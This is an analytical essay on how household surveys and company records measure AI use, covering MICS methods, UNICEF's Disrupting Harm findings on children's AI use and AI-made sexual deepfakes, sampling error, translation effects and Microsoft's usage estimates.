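If doctors gave antibiotics to all 14 children with pneumonia and to none of the other 49, the measured treatment rate would be 22%, even though the care was perfect. A health ministry that tried to raise the rate would encourage doctors to prescribe antibiotics to children who did not need them.

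Asking about the past four weeks would capture more real cases, and Campbell and colleagues calculated that it would raise the 22% to 33%. Hazir and colleagues found that caregivers' answers were as accurate after four weeks as after two. However, *A prospective validation study in South-West Nigeria on caregiver report* (2018) found that the share of caregivers who correctly recalled their child's antibiotics fell from 62% after two weeks to 49% after eight. Arnold and Khan considered the evidence too mixed to justify a change, and thought that using different periods for different illnesses would confuse respondents.

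Pictures and samples can help people recall something they once knew. In the Nigerian study, a board of sample pills raised correct recall after eight weeks from 49% to 82%. But such aids are unlikely to help with something a person never knew. In research for *Chlorhexidine for facility-based umbilical cord care* (2021), observers in Bangladesh and Nepal saw hospital staff put antiseptic on the umbilical cords of about 97% of newborns. When interviewers asked the mothers about it as they left hospital, more than two-thirds answered "don't know". The mothers had little time to forget, so most had probably never noticed or been told.

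Hancioglu and Arnold accept that a household survey cannot collect what respondents do not know, and MICS has narrowed some of its questions and claims accordingly. It asks whether anyone took blood from a feverish child's finger, but does not ask for the malaria test result, which health workers may not have told the parent. Around 2012 it also replaced the term "suspected pneumonia" with "symptoms of acute respiratory infection". It still reports whether parents sought care for those symptoms, which they can be expected to know.

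### Differences that arise in the field

An interviewer who records a four-year-old as five no longer has to complete the questionnaire for children under five. Hancioglu and Arnold call such misrecording a continuing problem in some surveys. It distorts the results if the children left out differ from those included, and it can make two countries look different because one supervised its interviewers better. The programme guards against this mainly by checking the ages in the data while teams are still in the field.

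Surveys are also less comparable when countries fail to add local health workers or treatments to the lists of answers. To catch such mistakes, countries test the questionnaire in every interview language before fieldwork and report any problems. But governments have the final say over the content. Arnold and Khan write that countries often want to keep questions known to work badly, because dropping them would mean they could no longer track a trend.

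MICS asks about births over a shorter period than the DHS does. This gives a more recent figure, but it covers fewer births and so has a wider margin of error.

MICS misses people who live outside ordinary households because its sampling frame leaves them out, and better fieldwork cannot fix that. The DHS covers people who move around slightly better because it also lists visitors who slept in the home the night before, while MICS lists only usual residents. A survey of AI use with the same frame would probably miss many students in dormitories and would need a separate sample to include them.

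### A new index and a broken trend

From 2009, MICS used a ten-question Early Childhood Development Index (ECDI) to measure the share of children aged 36 to 59 months who were developing as expected in at least three of four areas: literacy and numeracy, physical development, social and emotional development, and learning. The index did not fit the Sustainable Development Goals well, because their indicator starts at 24 months and divides development into health, learning and psychosocial well-being.

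UNICEF spent five years developing a replacement, the ECDI2030, and tested it in eight countries (Petrowski, Cappa and Dia, 2022, *Two years on*). Its 20 questions take a mother about three minutes to answer. A child counts as on track after reaching a minimum number of milestones for their age, rising from 7 at 24 to 29 months to 15 at 48 to 59 months.

UNICEF's *SDG indicator metadata* (2025) states that results from the two indexes "may not be fully comparable" and advises caution in interpreting them. UNICEF publishes them as separate series and does not adjust the old results. Analysts could not recalculate the old figures because the old questionnaire lacked at least half of the new questions. By April 2025, about 15 countries had results from the new index and 78 from the old one, so the change affects comparisons between countries as well as trends within them.

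The break between the older and newer indexes may be small for some purposes. *Using UNICEF's Early Child Development Index 2030 to identify young children* (2025) reports that estimates of significant cognitive delay from the two indexes correlated very highly, though the newer index gave slightly higher figures. Firmly linking the two series would still require a period in which interviewers use both sets of questions, so that analysts can measure the difference.

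### Longer interviews and late reports

Hancioglu and Arnold write that UNICEF intended MICS to be relatively quick and light. By the fifth round it had 166 indicators and about seven times as many questions as the first. The number of indicators grew most, proportionally, in the third round, which Khan and Hancioglu attribute to two new sets of international goals and to the wish to keep the old indicators so that trends could still be tracked. Keeping them helped produce the two-hour interviews that worried the programme's own staff. The seventh round's shorter base questionnaires should ease the burden.

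Results also take a long time to appear. For national surveys carried out in 2011, the final MICS report came out 12 to 13 months after fieldwork on average. DHS final reports took 10 to 12 months, but the DHS also published preliminary results after three. The births in a MICS report took place about a year before the interview on average, so they were roughly two years in the past when the report came out.

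More recent surveys suggest that countries can now publish some results sooner. Ukraine finished its fieldwork in March 2026 and released snapshots of the key results later that year. Full reports still take longer. Nepal's report on its 2024–25 survey came out in 2026. A year's delay matters little for a figure that changes slowly, such as the stunting rate. But by the time a report on AI came out, companies might have replaced many of the systems that respondents described.

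### Which questions a household can answer

People are fairly reliable about distinctive events they took part in, such as having an operation or taking a sick child to a clinic. *Can women's reports in client exit interviews be used* (2023) compared women's answers with observed antenatal care in Malawi and found that they reported receiving tablets more accurately than receiving advice. By analogy, most people could probably say whether they used a chatbot last week. They would be less reliable about what it advised, and few could say whether an insurer used AI to assess their claim.

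Rare harms would be hard to measure even if people knew about them. Suppose a chatbot has harmed 2% of teenagers, and a survey question about this has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Out of 1,000 teenagers, 16 would correctly report harm and 49 would report it by mistake, giving an estimate of 6.5%. Surveying the roughly 45,000 households needed for a precise estimate would narrow the margin of error but wouldn't correct this bias. Some of the money would be better spent on checking a sample of the answers, for example through clinical interviews.

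## UNICEF's household surveys of children's AI use and AI-made sexual images

UNICEF has already interviewed thousands of children in their homes about AI, including a question about AI-made sexual images. It did this through Disrupting Harm, a research project separate from MICS that studies how people use digital technology to sexually exploit and abuse children. UNICEF's research office, Innocenti, runs the project with ECPAT International, a network of organisations that work against child sexual exploitation, and INTERPOL, the international police organisation. Safe Online, a fund for children's safety on the internet, pays for it.

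According to UNICEF's project page, *Disrupting Harm*, the first phase covered 13 countries in Africa and South-East Asia between 2019 and 2022. The second phase began in 2023 and added Armenia, Brazil, Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Jordan, Mexico, Montenegro, Morocco, North Macedonia, Pakistan, Serbia and Tunisia. The questions on AI come from this second phase, which is probably the closest thing so far to a MICS for AI because interviewers asked the same questions of probability samples of households in many countries.

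UNICEF supports both programmes. National statistical offices usually carry out MICS, while UNICEF and the polling company Ipsos carried out the Disrupting Harm surveys. The questionnaires also have different origins. End Violence's *Disrupting Harm (Global)* describes a plan for that programme's first phase to build on Global Kids Online, UNICEF's existing method for surveying children about the internet. Montenegro has taken part in both programmes, and UNICEF Montenegro's *Publications and surveys 2026* (2026) lists their results as separate publications, five months apart.

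MICS has a module on mass media and information technology. In the sixth round, interviewers asked women and men aged 15 to 49 whether they had used a computer, the internet or a mobile phone. They also asked about skills, such as attaching a file to an email or putting a formula in a spreadsheet, but not about AI. Countries may have added a question about AI in the seventh round, but UNICEF's own estimates of children's AI use come from Disrupting Harm.

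### Who took part

In each country, interviewers questioned about 1,000 children aged 12 to 17 and one parent or caregiver of each child. ECPAT, INTERPOL and UNICEF's *Disrupting Harm in Serbia* (2026) describes a random cluster sample drawn in three stages. Interviewers asked most of the questions themselves, but children entered their answers about sexual violence directly into a tablet to keep those answers confidential.

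According to UNICEF, 91% to 100% of the population, depending on the country, lived in places that could be selected for the survey. In Serbia, the survey left out remote areas with 0.6% of the population. In Brazil, it left out the 5% living in areas that interviewers could not reach or enter safely, according to ECPAT, INTERPOL and UNICEF's *Disrupting Harm in Brazil* (2026).

Although coverage was high, the response rate was only 49% in Serbia and 53% in Brazil. Both rates are far below the 98% for young children in Nepal's MICS survey. However, the two programmes may calculate response rates differently, and a toddler's mother is easier to find at home than a teenager. Disrupting Harm also needed both a parent and a child to take part, so if either refused, the survey presumably lost both. If families with a bad experience online were less willing to take part, the results would be too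 low, and the margin of error would not reflect this.

The surveys also excluded children who had not used the internet in the previous three months and children living outside private households, such as in institutions. The first exclusion hardly matters in Serbia, where almost every child of this age is online, but it matters more in countries where fewer children are. If half of a country's children use the internet, a finding that 18% of those internet users have used AI might mean that only 9% of all children have. UNICEF's *1 in 5 children across 21 countries have experienced tech-facilitated sexual exploitation* (2026) states that its findings represent internet-using children rather than all children.

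The parents also do not represent adults in general, because all of them have a child aged 12 to 17 and more than 80% of those interviewed in Serbia and Brazil were women.

### What children and parents reported about AI

UNICEF's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents*, published in June 2026, gives results for all twelve countries except Morocco and Tunisia. Between 18% and 50% of children had used AI at least once, depending on the country. The average was 38%, which UNICEF estimates amounts to at least 20 million children. Boys and girls were about equally likely to have used it, but use was higher among children aged 15 to 17 (44%) than among those aged 12 to 14 (33%). An average of 12% of parents and caregivers had used AI.

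Homework was the most common purpose. On average, 60% of the children who had used AI had used it for homework, 47% to find information, 30% to create or edit images or videos, and 24% to translate. An average of 11% had asked it for advice about things that worried them, and in one country 21% had. That 21% may be quite imprecise, because if 18% of 1,000 children use AI, only about 180 can answer a question about what they use it for.

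Interviewers asked all the children about their worries, including those who had never used AI.

| Worry about AI | Children | Parents or caregivers |
|---|---|---|
| People using it to scam or trick others | 34% | 40% |
| People using it to spread false information | 32% | 36% |
| People using it to make fake sexual images or videos | 26% | 31% |
| AI giving me bad advice | 15% | 18% |
| AI taking my future job | 14% | 17% |
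| None of these | 24% | 17% |
| Did not know or preferred not to answer | 23% | 27% |

The worries varied widely by country. For example, the share of children worried about bad advice ranged from 5% to 41%. UNICEF concludes that children need to learn more about AI's limitations. That may be true, but these answers measure attitudes and provide little evidence of harm or benefit. Children may worry about scams without having encountered one, or have no worries because their experiences have been good.

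UNICEF also reads too much into a finding about parents. Children whose parents restricted their online activities were less likely to have used AI, and UNICEF says in its brief that this "points to the negative outcome of over restriction". But parents probably restrict younger children more, and younger children use AI less anyway. ECPAT, INTERPOL and UNICEF acknowledge in their report on Serbia that the survey cannot establish cause and effect, because it questioned each child only once.

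### What the question on AI use could detect

Interviewers asked whether people had ever used AI and gave the examples of ChatGPT, My AI on Snapchat, Bing Chat, Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Midjourney. The possible answers were "Yes", "No", "Prefer not to say" and "I don't know what artificial intelligence is".

All six products generate text or images. UNICEF points out that children's overall contact with AI may be higher than the survey shows, because they also encounter other kinds of algorithms, such as those that recommend videos. In Parikh and colleagues' terms, the question measures personal exposure and misses most ambient exposure.

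The last answer is useful because it separates children who have decided against AI from those who have never heard of it. In the countries with the fewest users, a substantial number of children did not know what AI was. Some of them may still have used it, perhaps through a photo app that was not among the examples. Counting them all as non-users would understate AI use, especially where the term is least familiar, and could exaggerate the differences between countries.

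The list of products also goes out of date quickly. Microsoft renamed Bing Chat as Copilot in November 2023, five months before fieldwork began in Serbia. Three of the six products are image generators, and Google's Gemini is missing. UNICEF will need to update the examples if it repeats the survey, but a new list might remind more children that they have used AI, which could make the measured increase in use larger than the real one.

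The "ever used" question also has no reference period, so a child who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 counts the same as one who uses it every evening. It cannot show whether children have stopped using AI, because anyone who has used it once still counts as a user.

UNICEF published the results more than a year after the last interviews, which took place in early 2025, and almost two years after the Serbian ones. UNICEF says that use has probably grown since. The delay also complicates its claim of an "AI divide" between these countries and richer ones. UNICEF compares its results with the EU Kids Online (2026) finding that about seven in ten children in Europe use generative AI. The European interviews took place about a year later, between April 2025 and April 2026, so part of the gap may be due to the difference in dates.

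### Two mistakes in the publicity

A statement UNICEF issued with the brief is titled *Children are adopting AI technologies more than three times faster than adults* (2026). The survey found that 38% of children and 12% of parents had used AI, so children were about three times as likely to have used it, as the brief states. But measuring the speed of adoption requires data from two dates, and each country was surveyed only once.

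If 33% of children and 2% of parents had used AI a year earlier, use would have risen by five percentage points among children and ten among parents. Parents would then have been adopting AI faster than children, but the survey results would be the same.

The statement also says that more than 2 million children, "or 1 in 10", ask AI for advice about things that worry them. In the survey, 11% of the children who use AI do this. Since 38% of children use AI, that is about 4% of all the children surveyed, or 1 in 25.

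UNICEF's population estimates support the lower figure. Its published counts and percentages imply that nine of the ten countries together have about 59 million internet-using children aged 12 to 17. Two million is between 3% and 4% of that total.

The brief makes a similar mistake when it compares the 11% with a Brazilian study in which 10% of internet-using children discussed personal problems with generative AI. UNICEF calls the two results similar, but its 11% is a percentage of AI users only. As a percentage of all children online, UNICEF's figure would be about 4%, less than half the Brazilian one.

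Standard tables are meant to prevent these kinds of error. A MICS table states each indicator's denominator, so anyone writing a press release can check it.

### How UNICEF estimated the number of sexual deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording made or altered with AI. In February 2026, UNICEF reported in *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) that people had turned images of at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries into sexual deepfakes within a year. In some countries, as many as 1 in 25 children were affected.

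Children read the sentence "Someone used Artificial Intelligence to create fake sexual images or videos of me" and entered how often this had happened in the past year, from "never" to "very often". UNICEF's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026), a report on both phases of the project, explains that analysts counted every answer except "never" as a yes. To turn the percentages into numbers of children, UNICEF used a simple model:

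**children affected = survey percentage × population aged 12 to 17 × share of children who use the internet**

The population figures are UN estimates for 2024. UNICEF made the calculation for each country and added up the results.

The February statement says that 1.2 million children "disclosed" this abuse, and an AFP story in Arab News repeated that they "said" it had happened to them, but the surveys reached only about 11,000 children. The later report gives figures for nine countries that total 1.1 million. The last column below is a rough calculation that assumes 1,000 interviews per country and ignores the survey weights.

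| Country | Share of internet-using children | Estimated number of children | Approximate yes answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 3.0% | 502,000 | 30 |
| Pakistan | 1.2% | 280,000 | 12 |
| Mexico | 1.4% | 180,000 | 14 |
| Colombia | 2.2% | 96,000 | 22 |
| Dominican Republic | 4.1% | 47,000 | 41 |
| North Macedonia | 4.3% | 5,300 | 43 |
| Serbia | 0.6% | 2,300 | 6 |
| Armenia | 0.6% | 1,200 | 6 |
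| Montenegro | 0.4% | 200 | 4 |

The estimate of 1.1 million is scaled up from about 180 children who answered yes. Scaling up from a sample is a sound method, and MICS uses it too. But Brazil, Pakistan and Mexico account for 86% of the total and only about 56 of the yes answers. In Pakistan, each yes represents more than 20,000 children, so six more would have raised the total by about 140,000.

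### Why the true number could be higher or lower

UNICEF calls its estimate a minimum because many children do not report abuse, even in a confidential survey. They may also be unaware of it, since someone can make a fake image from an ordinary photograph and share it in a group chat the child never sees. Mothers in Bangladesh and Nepal similarly could not report antiseptic cord care because they were unaware of it.

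A child who does see the image may not know how it was made, or have any way of finding out. In the Brazilian research, a young woman described fake sexual images that someone had made from an ordinary Facebook photo and that spread among her classmates. Her account does not show whether the person used AI or older editing software. The harm to a victim may be much the same either way.

However, mistaken answers can make the estimate too high, as they did for the rare injections in Mozambique. Suppose that the true rate is 2%, that 60% of the affected children know about the images and report them, and that 1% of the other children say yes by mistake. The survey would then find 1.2% plus 0.98%, or about 2.2%. This is close to the true rate, yet almost half of the yes answers would be wrong. UNICEF's figure is a minimum only if missed cases outnumber mistaken yes answers.

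### Comparing countries and phases

Most of UNICEF's publicity in September 2026 was about a larger estimate, that 20 million children in 21 countries had experienced some form of technology-facilitated sexual exploitation or abuse in a single year. That total does not include AI-made images, because UNICEF combined the two phases using only the seven questions asked in both, and the question about AI was new in the second.

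The national reports from the second phase use nine questions, including the one about AI, so their figures can be higher. For example, Safe Online (2026) gives 6% for Pakistan in a guide for journalists, while UNICEF's report gives 5%. For Serbia, the national report gives 10% and the international one gives 9%. UNICEF's approach is sound, like its recalculation of MICS figures, but a new kind of harm will be missing from the main trend for as long as the trend has to include the first phase.

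Safe Online and UNICEF disagree about whether the results can be compared between countries. Safe Online says the method "enables countries to compare results". UNICEF warns readers not to use its main table to rank or compare countries, and it attaches similar caveats to the figures on AI-made images. Children in some countries may be more likely than those in others to recognise abuse, and more willing to report it.

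UNICEF's position is more convincing. The rate of AI-made sexual images was 4.3% in North Macedonia and 0.6% in neighbouring Serbia, a gap too large to be due to sampling error, even if the design effect is 2. More children in North Macedonia may have suffered this abuse, or more may have felt able to report it, and we cannot tell which even though the surveys used identical questions and similar samples.

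The project's publications are not entirely consistent about whether its surveys measure prevalence, meaning how common the abuse is. ECPAT, INTERPOL and UNICEF write in one report that the Brazilian survey "does not intend to measure prevalence", but the same report estimates that 3 million Brazilian children experienced the abuse in one year.

### How precise a survey of 1,000 children can be

A sample of 1,000 is large enough to measure a common experience such as using AI. If 38% of children say yes, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way, or a little over 4 if the design effect is 2. So we can safely conclude that children in a country at 50% were more likely to report using AI than children in one at 18%.

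For rarer experiences, the margin is large compared with the figure itself. About 4% of the children surveyed had asked AI for advice about their worries, and about 4% in the worst-affected countries reported a sexual deepfake. With 1,000 children, an estimate of 4% has a margin of error of:

**1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000) = 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points**

With a design effect of 2, the margin of error is 1.7 points, so the true figure could plausibly be between 2.3% and 5.7%. Brazil's estimate of 3% would have a margin of about 1.5 points. This means that even if every child answered correctly, the true number behind its estimate of 502,000 children could be as low as 250,000 or as high as 750,000.

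Changes over time would be even harder to measure. If UNICEF returned to a country and the measured rate of sexual deepfakes had risen from 2% to 4%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.1 points, assuming 1,000 children in each survey and a design effect of 2. That is slightly larger than the 2-point rise, so the surveys could not rule out that the abuse had not increased at all.

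The sample-size formula in the MICS manual allows a margin of error of 12% of the indicator's value, which for a rate of 4% is about half a percentage point. Achieving this would take a sample of about 6,700 children, or 13,300 with a design effect of 2. Nepal's entire MICS sample was 12,960 households, and many would have had no child aged 12 to 17.

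## Why figures for AI use disagree: other surveys and company records

A larger sample would make UNICEF's estimates more precise, but it wouldn't settle what counts as using AI. Several organisations measured AI use in the United States in 2025, and their results ranged from 18% to 78%.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared three of the surveys for the Federal Reserve. The Census Bureau surveys businesses, the Real-Time Population Survey covers individuals, and the Survey of Business Uncertainty covers executives. Microsoft's estimate and the AmeriSpeak survey that Parikh and colleagues analysed provide two more figures.

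| Source | What the figure covers | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms that use AI in any business function | December 2025 | 18% |
| Microsoft | People aged 15 to 64 who use AI | Second half of 2025 | 28% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | People who use generative AI outside work | November 2025 | 50% |
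| AmeriSpeak | Adults who use generative AI for a personal purpose | 2025 | 57% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose employer uses AI | November 2025 | 78% |

Several of these figures can be true at once. An accountant who never uses AI still counts towards the 78% if her colleagues use it, and her firm counts once in the Census Bureau's 18% whether it employs five people or 50,000. The 28%, 50% and 57% are harder to reconcile because all three are meant to describe ordinary people's use.

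Even a single survey can produce very different figures, depending on which measure of use is quoted. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, 35% had done so in the previous week, and 12% had done so every day. Another survey that Allen cites found daily use of 33%, but only among workers who already use generative AI. If 41% of workers use it, that is about 14% of all workers, close to the 12% in the first survey.

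### How a change of wording raised the American figure

From September 2023, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it changed this to "in any of its business functions", which also covers marketing and accounts. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that the share of firms using AI immediately jumped from about 10% to 17%. It then stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

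Allen found that the jump differed greatly between industries, from 47% in professional services to 159% in manufacturing, perhaps because many manufacturers use AI in the office but not on the production line. Multiplying all the old figures by 1.7 would therefore give the wrong trend for both industries.

The St. Louis Fed tried a different conversion, based on a European questionnaire that covers AI for any business purpose. About five times as many European firms use AI for some purpose as use it for production. The bank applied this pattern to the United States and predicted that 34% of firms would use AI, twice the share the Census Bureau then found with its new question. Part of the remaining gap may arise because the European questionnaire lists eight specific technologies, which could remind firms of uses they would otherwise forget.

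The wording even affected whether Europe or the United States seemed to be ahead. European firms appeared to use AI more than American ones, although surveys of workers showed the opposite. When the St. Louis Fed compared only production uses, the United States led by about 7% to 4% in early 2025.

The results of firm surveys also depend on whether every firm counts equally. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in late 2025 and early 2026, or 32% if each firm counts in proportion to its workforce. Allen thinks differences in sampling and in the unit counted are probably the main reason the Census Bureau's 18% is below the executives' 78%. But weighting by employment closes only 14 points of that 60-point gap. Much of the rest may come from differences in the questions, or from executives who feel pressure to report that their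 firms use AI.

### What official surveys and online panels cover

Europe has the largest official survey of individuals' AI use. National statistical institutes surveyed around 330,000 people aged 16 to 74 in 2025, according to Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools* (2026). Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports that 33% had used generative AI in the previous three months.

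That average depends heavily on the age range. Among people aged 16 to 24 the figure was 64%, and among those aged 65 to 74 it was 7%. A survey that excluded people over 64 would have found higher use with the same question. The interviews took place in person, by phone or online, so differences between countries may also partly reflect differences in method.

According to OECD figures reported by Euronews (2026), more than a third of people in the organisation's 38 mostly rich member countries used generative AI in 2025. This is close to Eurostat's 33% but provides little independent support for it, since many OECD members are also in the EU and the two organisations probably use some of the same national surveys.

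Online panels are quicker to organise. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They used Dynata, a survey company, and set quotas for age, gender and education in each country. To study opinions on regulation, they ran an experiment in which people chose between hypothetical policies.

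The same design would measure AI use poorly, because an online panel leaves out people who are offline, as UNICEF's surveys of children do. With 2,000 respondents, the usual calculation would give a margin of error of about two percentage points, which would make the result look very reliable even though it doesn't account for the people left out. Quotas would not correct this, because every 60-year-old on the panel, for example, would still be someone who answers surveys online.

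### Which figures on young people can be compared

UNICEF's survey of children in ten countries found much lower AI use than studies in Europe and the United States. UNICEF cites the Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (February 2026) and EU Kids Online's European research. The most recent large survey is Gallup's study of more than 16,000 young people in 16 countries, which 404 Media reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026).

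| Survey | Who | When | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNICEF, 10 countries | Internet users aged 12 to 17 | Up to early 2025 | Ever used AI | 38% |
| Eurostat, EU | People aged 16 to 24 | 2025 | Used generative AI in the past three months | 64% |
| Pew, United States | Teenagers aged 13 to 17 | Published February 2026 | Used an AI chatbot | 64% |
| EU Kids Online, Europe | Children | April 2025 to April 2026 | Used generative AI, including AI built into other platforms | About 70% |
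| Gallup, 16 countries | People aged 15 to 22 | Reported November 2026 | Asked AI for advice | 68% |

Eurostat's and Pew's figures are both 64% by coincidence. Eurostat's covers only recent use by young adults, while Pew's covers teenagers' use of one type of AI.

The gap between UNICEF's 38% and Pew's 64% looks partly real. Age cannot explain it, because UNICEF found only 44% even among 15- to 17-year-olds. Leaving out children who were not online cannot explain it either, because including them would lower UNICEF's figure and widen the gap. Pew's later date explains some of the gap. Americans' use of generative AI outside work grew by 26% in the year to November 2025, and similar growth would have taken UNICEF's 38% to 48%. Use may have grown faster in countries that started from a low level, so the size of the real gap is very uncertain.

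Similar reasoning applies to Eurostat's figure. UNICEF asked whether people had ever used AI, while Eurostat asked whether they had used it in the past three months, so UNICEF's figure would have been higher if both had surveyed the same people. It was lower, which suggests that the gap would be wider if both surveys had used the same reference period. But Eurostat's age group includes university students and young workers, who may use AI more than schoolchildren do.

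The comparison with EU Kids Online is weaker. The European study was later and counted AI built into other platforms, which UNICEF's question and examples probably missed. Its national results ranged from 40% to 100%, while UNICEF's ranged from 18% to 50%. So some European countries may have had lower use than some of UNICEF's ten, even though the averages are far apart.

Gallup's 68% should not be compared with the roughly 4% of children in UNICEF's survey who had asked AI for advice about their worries. Gallup's respondents were older, answered more recently, and could presumably count advice about a recipe or a phone. UNICEF also cites an Italian study in which over 40% of teenagers aged 15 to 19 asked AI for help when they were sad, anxious or making important decisions. The Italian study's question is closer to UNICEF's than Gallup's is, but the study covers an older group and a wider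 range of problems than UNICEF's survey.

UNICEF's comparison of children with their parents holds up best, because both groups answered the same question in the same survey.

### When a question means different things in two languages

A translation can change a question's meaning, and this is much harder to notice than a difference in age or date. In UNICEF's survey, the share of children worried about "AI giving me bad advice" ranged from 5% to 41% between countries. If one translator wrote "incorrect advice" and another "immoral advice", a child who thinks chatbots are polite but often wrong would say yes in the first language and no in the second.

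Questions have measurement invariance if they work in the same way for different groups of people. To test for it, researchers ask several questions about the same attitude and model each answer roughly like this:

**answer = a + b × worry + error**

Here "worry" is how worried the person really is, *b* is how strongly the answer depends on that worry, and *a* is the average answer someone with no worry would give.

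The weakest level, configural invariance, requires the same set of questions to measure the same attitude in both groups. The "immoral advice" translation might fail this test because the answers could depend more on religious belief than on worry about AI. Metric invariance also requires *b* to be the same, which lets researchers compare relationships, such as whether heavy users worry less. Scalar invariance requires *a* to be the same too, and researchers can compare average levels of worry between countries only if it holds.

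Two teenagers in different countries might both have a true worry of 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. In the first country's language, *a* and *b* are both 1, so the first teenager answers 5. In the second, the word for "worried" is milder and people use it more readily, which raises *a* to 3, so the second teenager answers 7. The difference in wording alone makes the second country seem more worried. Metric invariance still holds, because an extra point of worry adds one point to the answer in either language. If *b* were only 0.5 in the second language, researchers could not safely compare relationships either.

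This kind of test cannot check a question that stands alone. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation, and found the most support in China, the United Kingdom and the United States and the least in India and South Africa. That order could partly reflect how readily people in each country choose the top of a seven-point scale. The policy ratings in the experiment have the same weakness because they also used a seven-point scale. People's choices between pairs of policies are less vulnerable because they did not involve a scale.

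Anchoring vignettes try to correct for differences in how people use a scale. The interviewer describes imaginary people, asks the respondent to rate them, and then asks for a rating of the respondent's own situation on the same scale. For example:

- Ana sometimes wonders whether a chatbot's advice is right, but it rarely bothers her.
- Carla lies awake thinking about mistakes a chatbot may have made.

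A respondent in the first country might give Ana 2, Carla 7 and herself 5. One in the second country might give Ana 4, Carla 9 and herself 7. Their own ratings differ by two points, but both place themselves between Ana and Carla, so an analyst would treat them as similarly worried.

The political scientist Gary King and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2004, showed that the correction can reverse a result. Chinese respondents rated their say in government higher than Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed once the researchers adjusted for the vignettes.

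The method works only if people judge themselves by the same standard as the imaginary characters and understand the stories the same way across countries. The second condition could easily fail for AI, since a person who has never seen a chatbot may not know what Ana is doing. Vignettes also lengthen the interview, and they cannot fix the "immoral advice" translation, because the two groups would still be rating different worries. But they might help with the basic question about use. Interviewers could describe someone who asks a phone for the weather forecast and ask whether that person has used AI.

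### How Microsoft estimates the number of AI users

Company records avoid these problems of wording, because nobody has to answer a question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) relies on Microsoft's estimates for its map of AI use. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain how Microsoft calculates its measure, AI User Share. An invented country shows the steps:

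1. Analysts begin with Windows users who agreed to share diagnostic data and who were active for at least 90 minutes in a month. They count how many visited any of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. Suppose 36% did.
2. If unusually few people in the country share their data, the analysts mix its figure with the global average. Suppose the sharing rate is half the average, which gives the two figures equal weight. With a global average of 24%, the 36% becomes 30%.
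3. They multiply by an estimate of the share of people who have a desktop computer or tablet. If this is 50%, then 15% of people use AI on such a device.
4. They multiply the 15% by the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic. If the ratio is 1.2, then 18% of people use AI on a phone.
5. They add 15% and 18%, then subtract an estimate of the people who use both. This is 15% of 18%, or 2.7%, so the final figure is 30.3%.

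The fifth step assumes that people who use AI on a computer are no more likely than anyone else to use it on a phone. In the example, only 18% of them would do so. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the true overlap is probably larger and that their method could overestimate use slightly. But the error could be more than slight, because if three-quarters of them used AI on both devices, the final figure would be eight points lower, at about 22%.

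In the third step, Microsoft estimates devices per person, then rescales the results so that the country with the fewest gets 10% and a country at the 90th percentile gets 100%. These percentages are positions on a scale, and the true share of people with a computer could be quite different. The results are therefore better suited to ranking countries than to estimating how many people in each one use AI.

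Even the rankings are doubtful in Europe, where Eurostat's survey provides a check. Microsoft's figures below are for the first half of 2025, close to the time of the European interviews.

| Country | Eurostat | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 56% | 45% |
| Denmark | 48% | 27% |
| Switzerland | 47% | 32% |
| Finland | 46% | 26% |
| Bulgaria | 23% | 25% |
| Italy | 20% | 26% |
| Romania | 18% | 15% |

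Eurostat found that Finns were twice as likely as Bulgarians to use generative AI, while Microsoft's estimates for the two countries are almost the same. Microsoft leaves out people over 64, who use AI much less, so its figures should be higher than Eurostat's, but for the first four countries they are 11 to 21 percentage points lower.

The second step may be partly responsible. Misra and colleagues say, without naming the countries, that the vast majority of users in parts of Europe do not share their data. If two countries have raw figures of 50% and 20% and both share data at half the average rate, mixing in the global average halves the gap between them. This would make differences within Europe look smaller than they are.

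A similar doubt applies to Microsoft's figure for the United States, which is probably too low. Microsoft put use there at 28% in late 2025, ranking the country 24th, behind 14 European countries, and Misra and colleagues describe the United States as underperforming for its income. But the Real-Time Population Survey found that about half of Americans were using generative AI outside work. A few months earlier, a third of people in the EU had used it for any purpose.

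Microsoft's estimates cover 147 economies, but only 111 of them have their own figure. The rest share a regional average, which is why Nigeria, Ghana and Mali all have 8.71%. Misra and colleagues divide an East African average by Burundi's very low rate of internet access, which gives the odd result that 55% of Burundi's internet users use AI, more than in Norway. They left such countries out of their analysis of internet users, but the number is still in their table.

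### Anthropic's and OpenAI's country data

Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on their own products, but neither company's figures show what share of people use AI. Anthropic reports how much people use its chatbot, Claude, relative to the working-age population. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) points out that this measures conversations, so one person who starts 100 conversations counts as much as 100 people who start one each.

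OpenAI ranks countries by ChatGPT use per person but does not publish the underlying rates. A country could double its use and keep the same rank if the countries ranked near it did the same. OpenAI also reports what share of each country's messages are about work, but the *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) notes that OpenAI does not break down use by work activity for individual countries other than the United States.

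*The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) used data from all three companies and found that AI use is higher in countries whose jobs are more exposed to AI. It estimated exposure from each country's mix of occupations. Exposure accounted for 77% of the variation between countries in Claude use, 81% of the variation in ChatGPT rankings and 61% of the variation in Microsoft's estimates.

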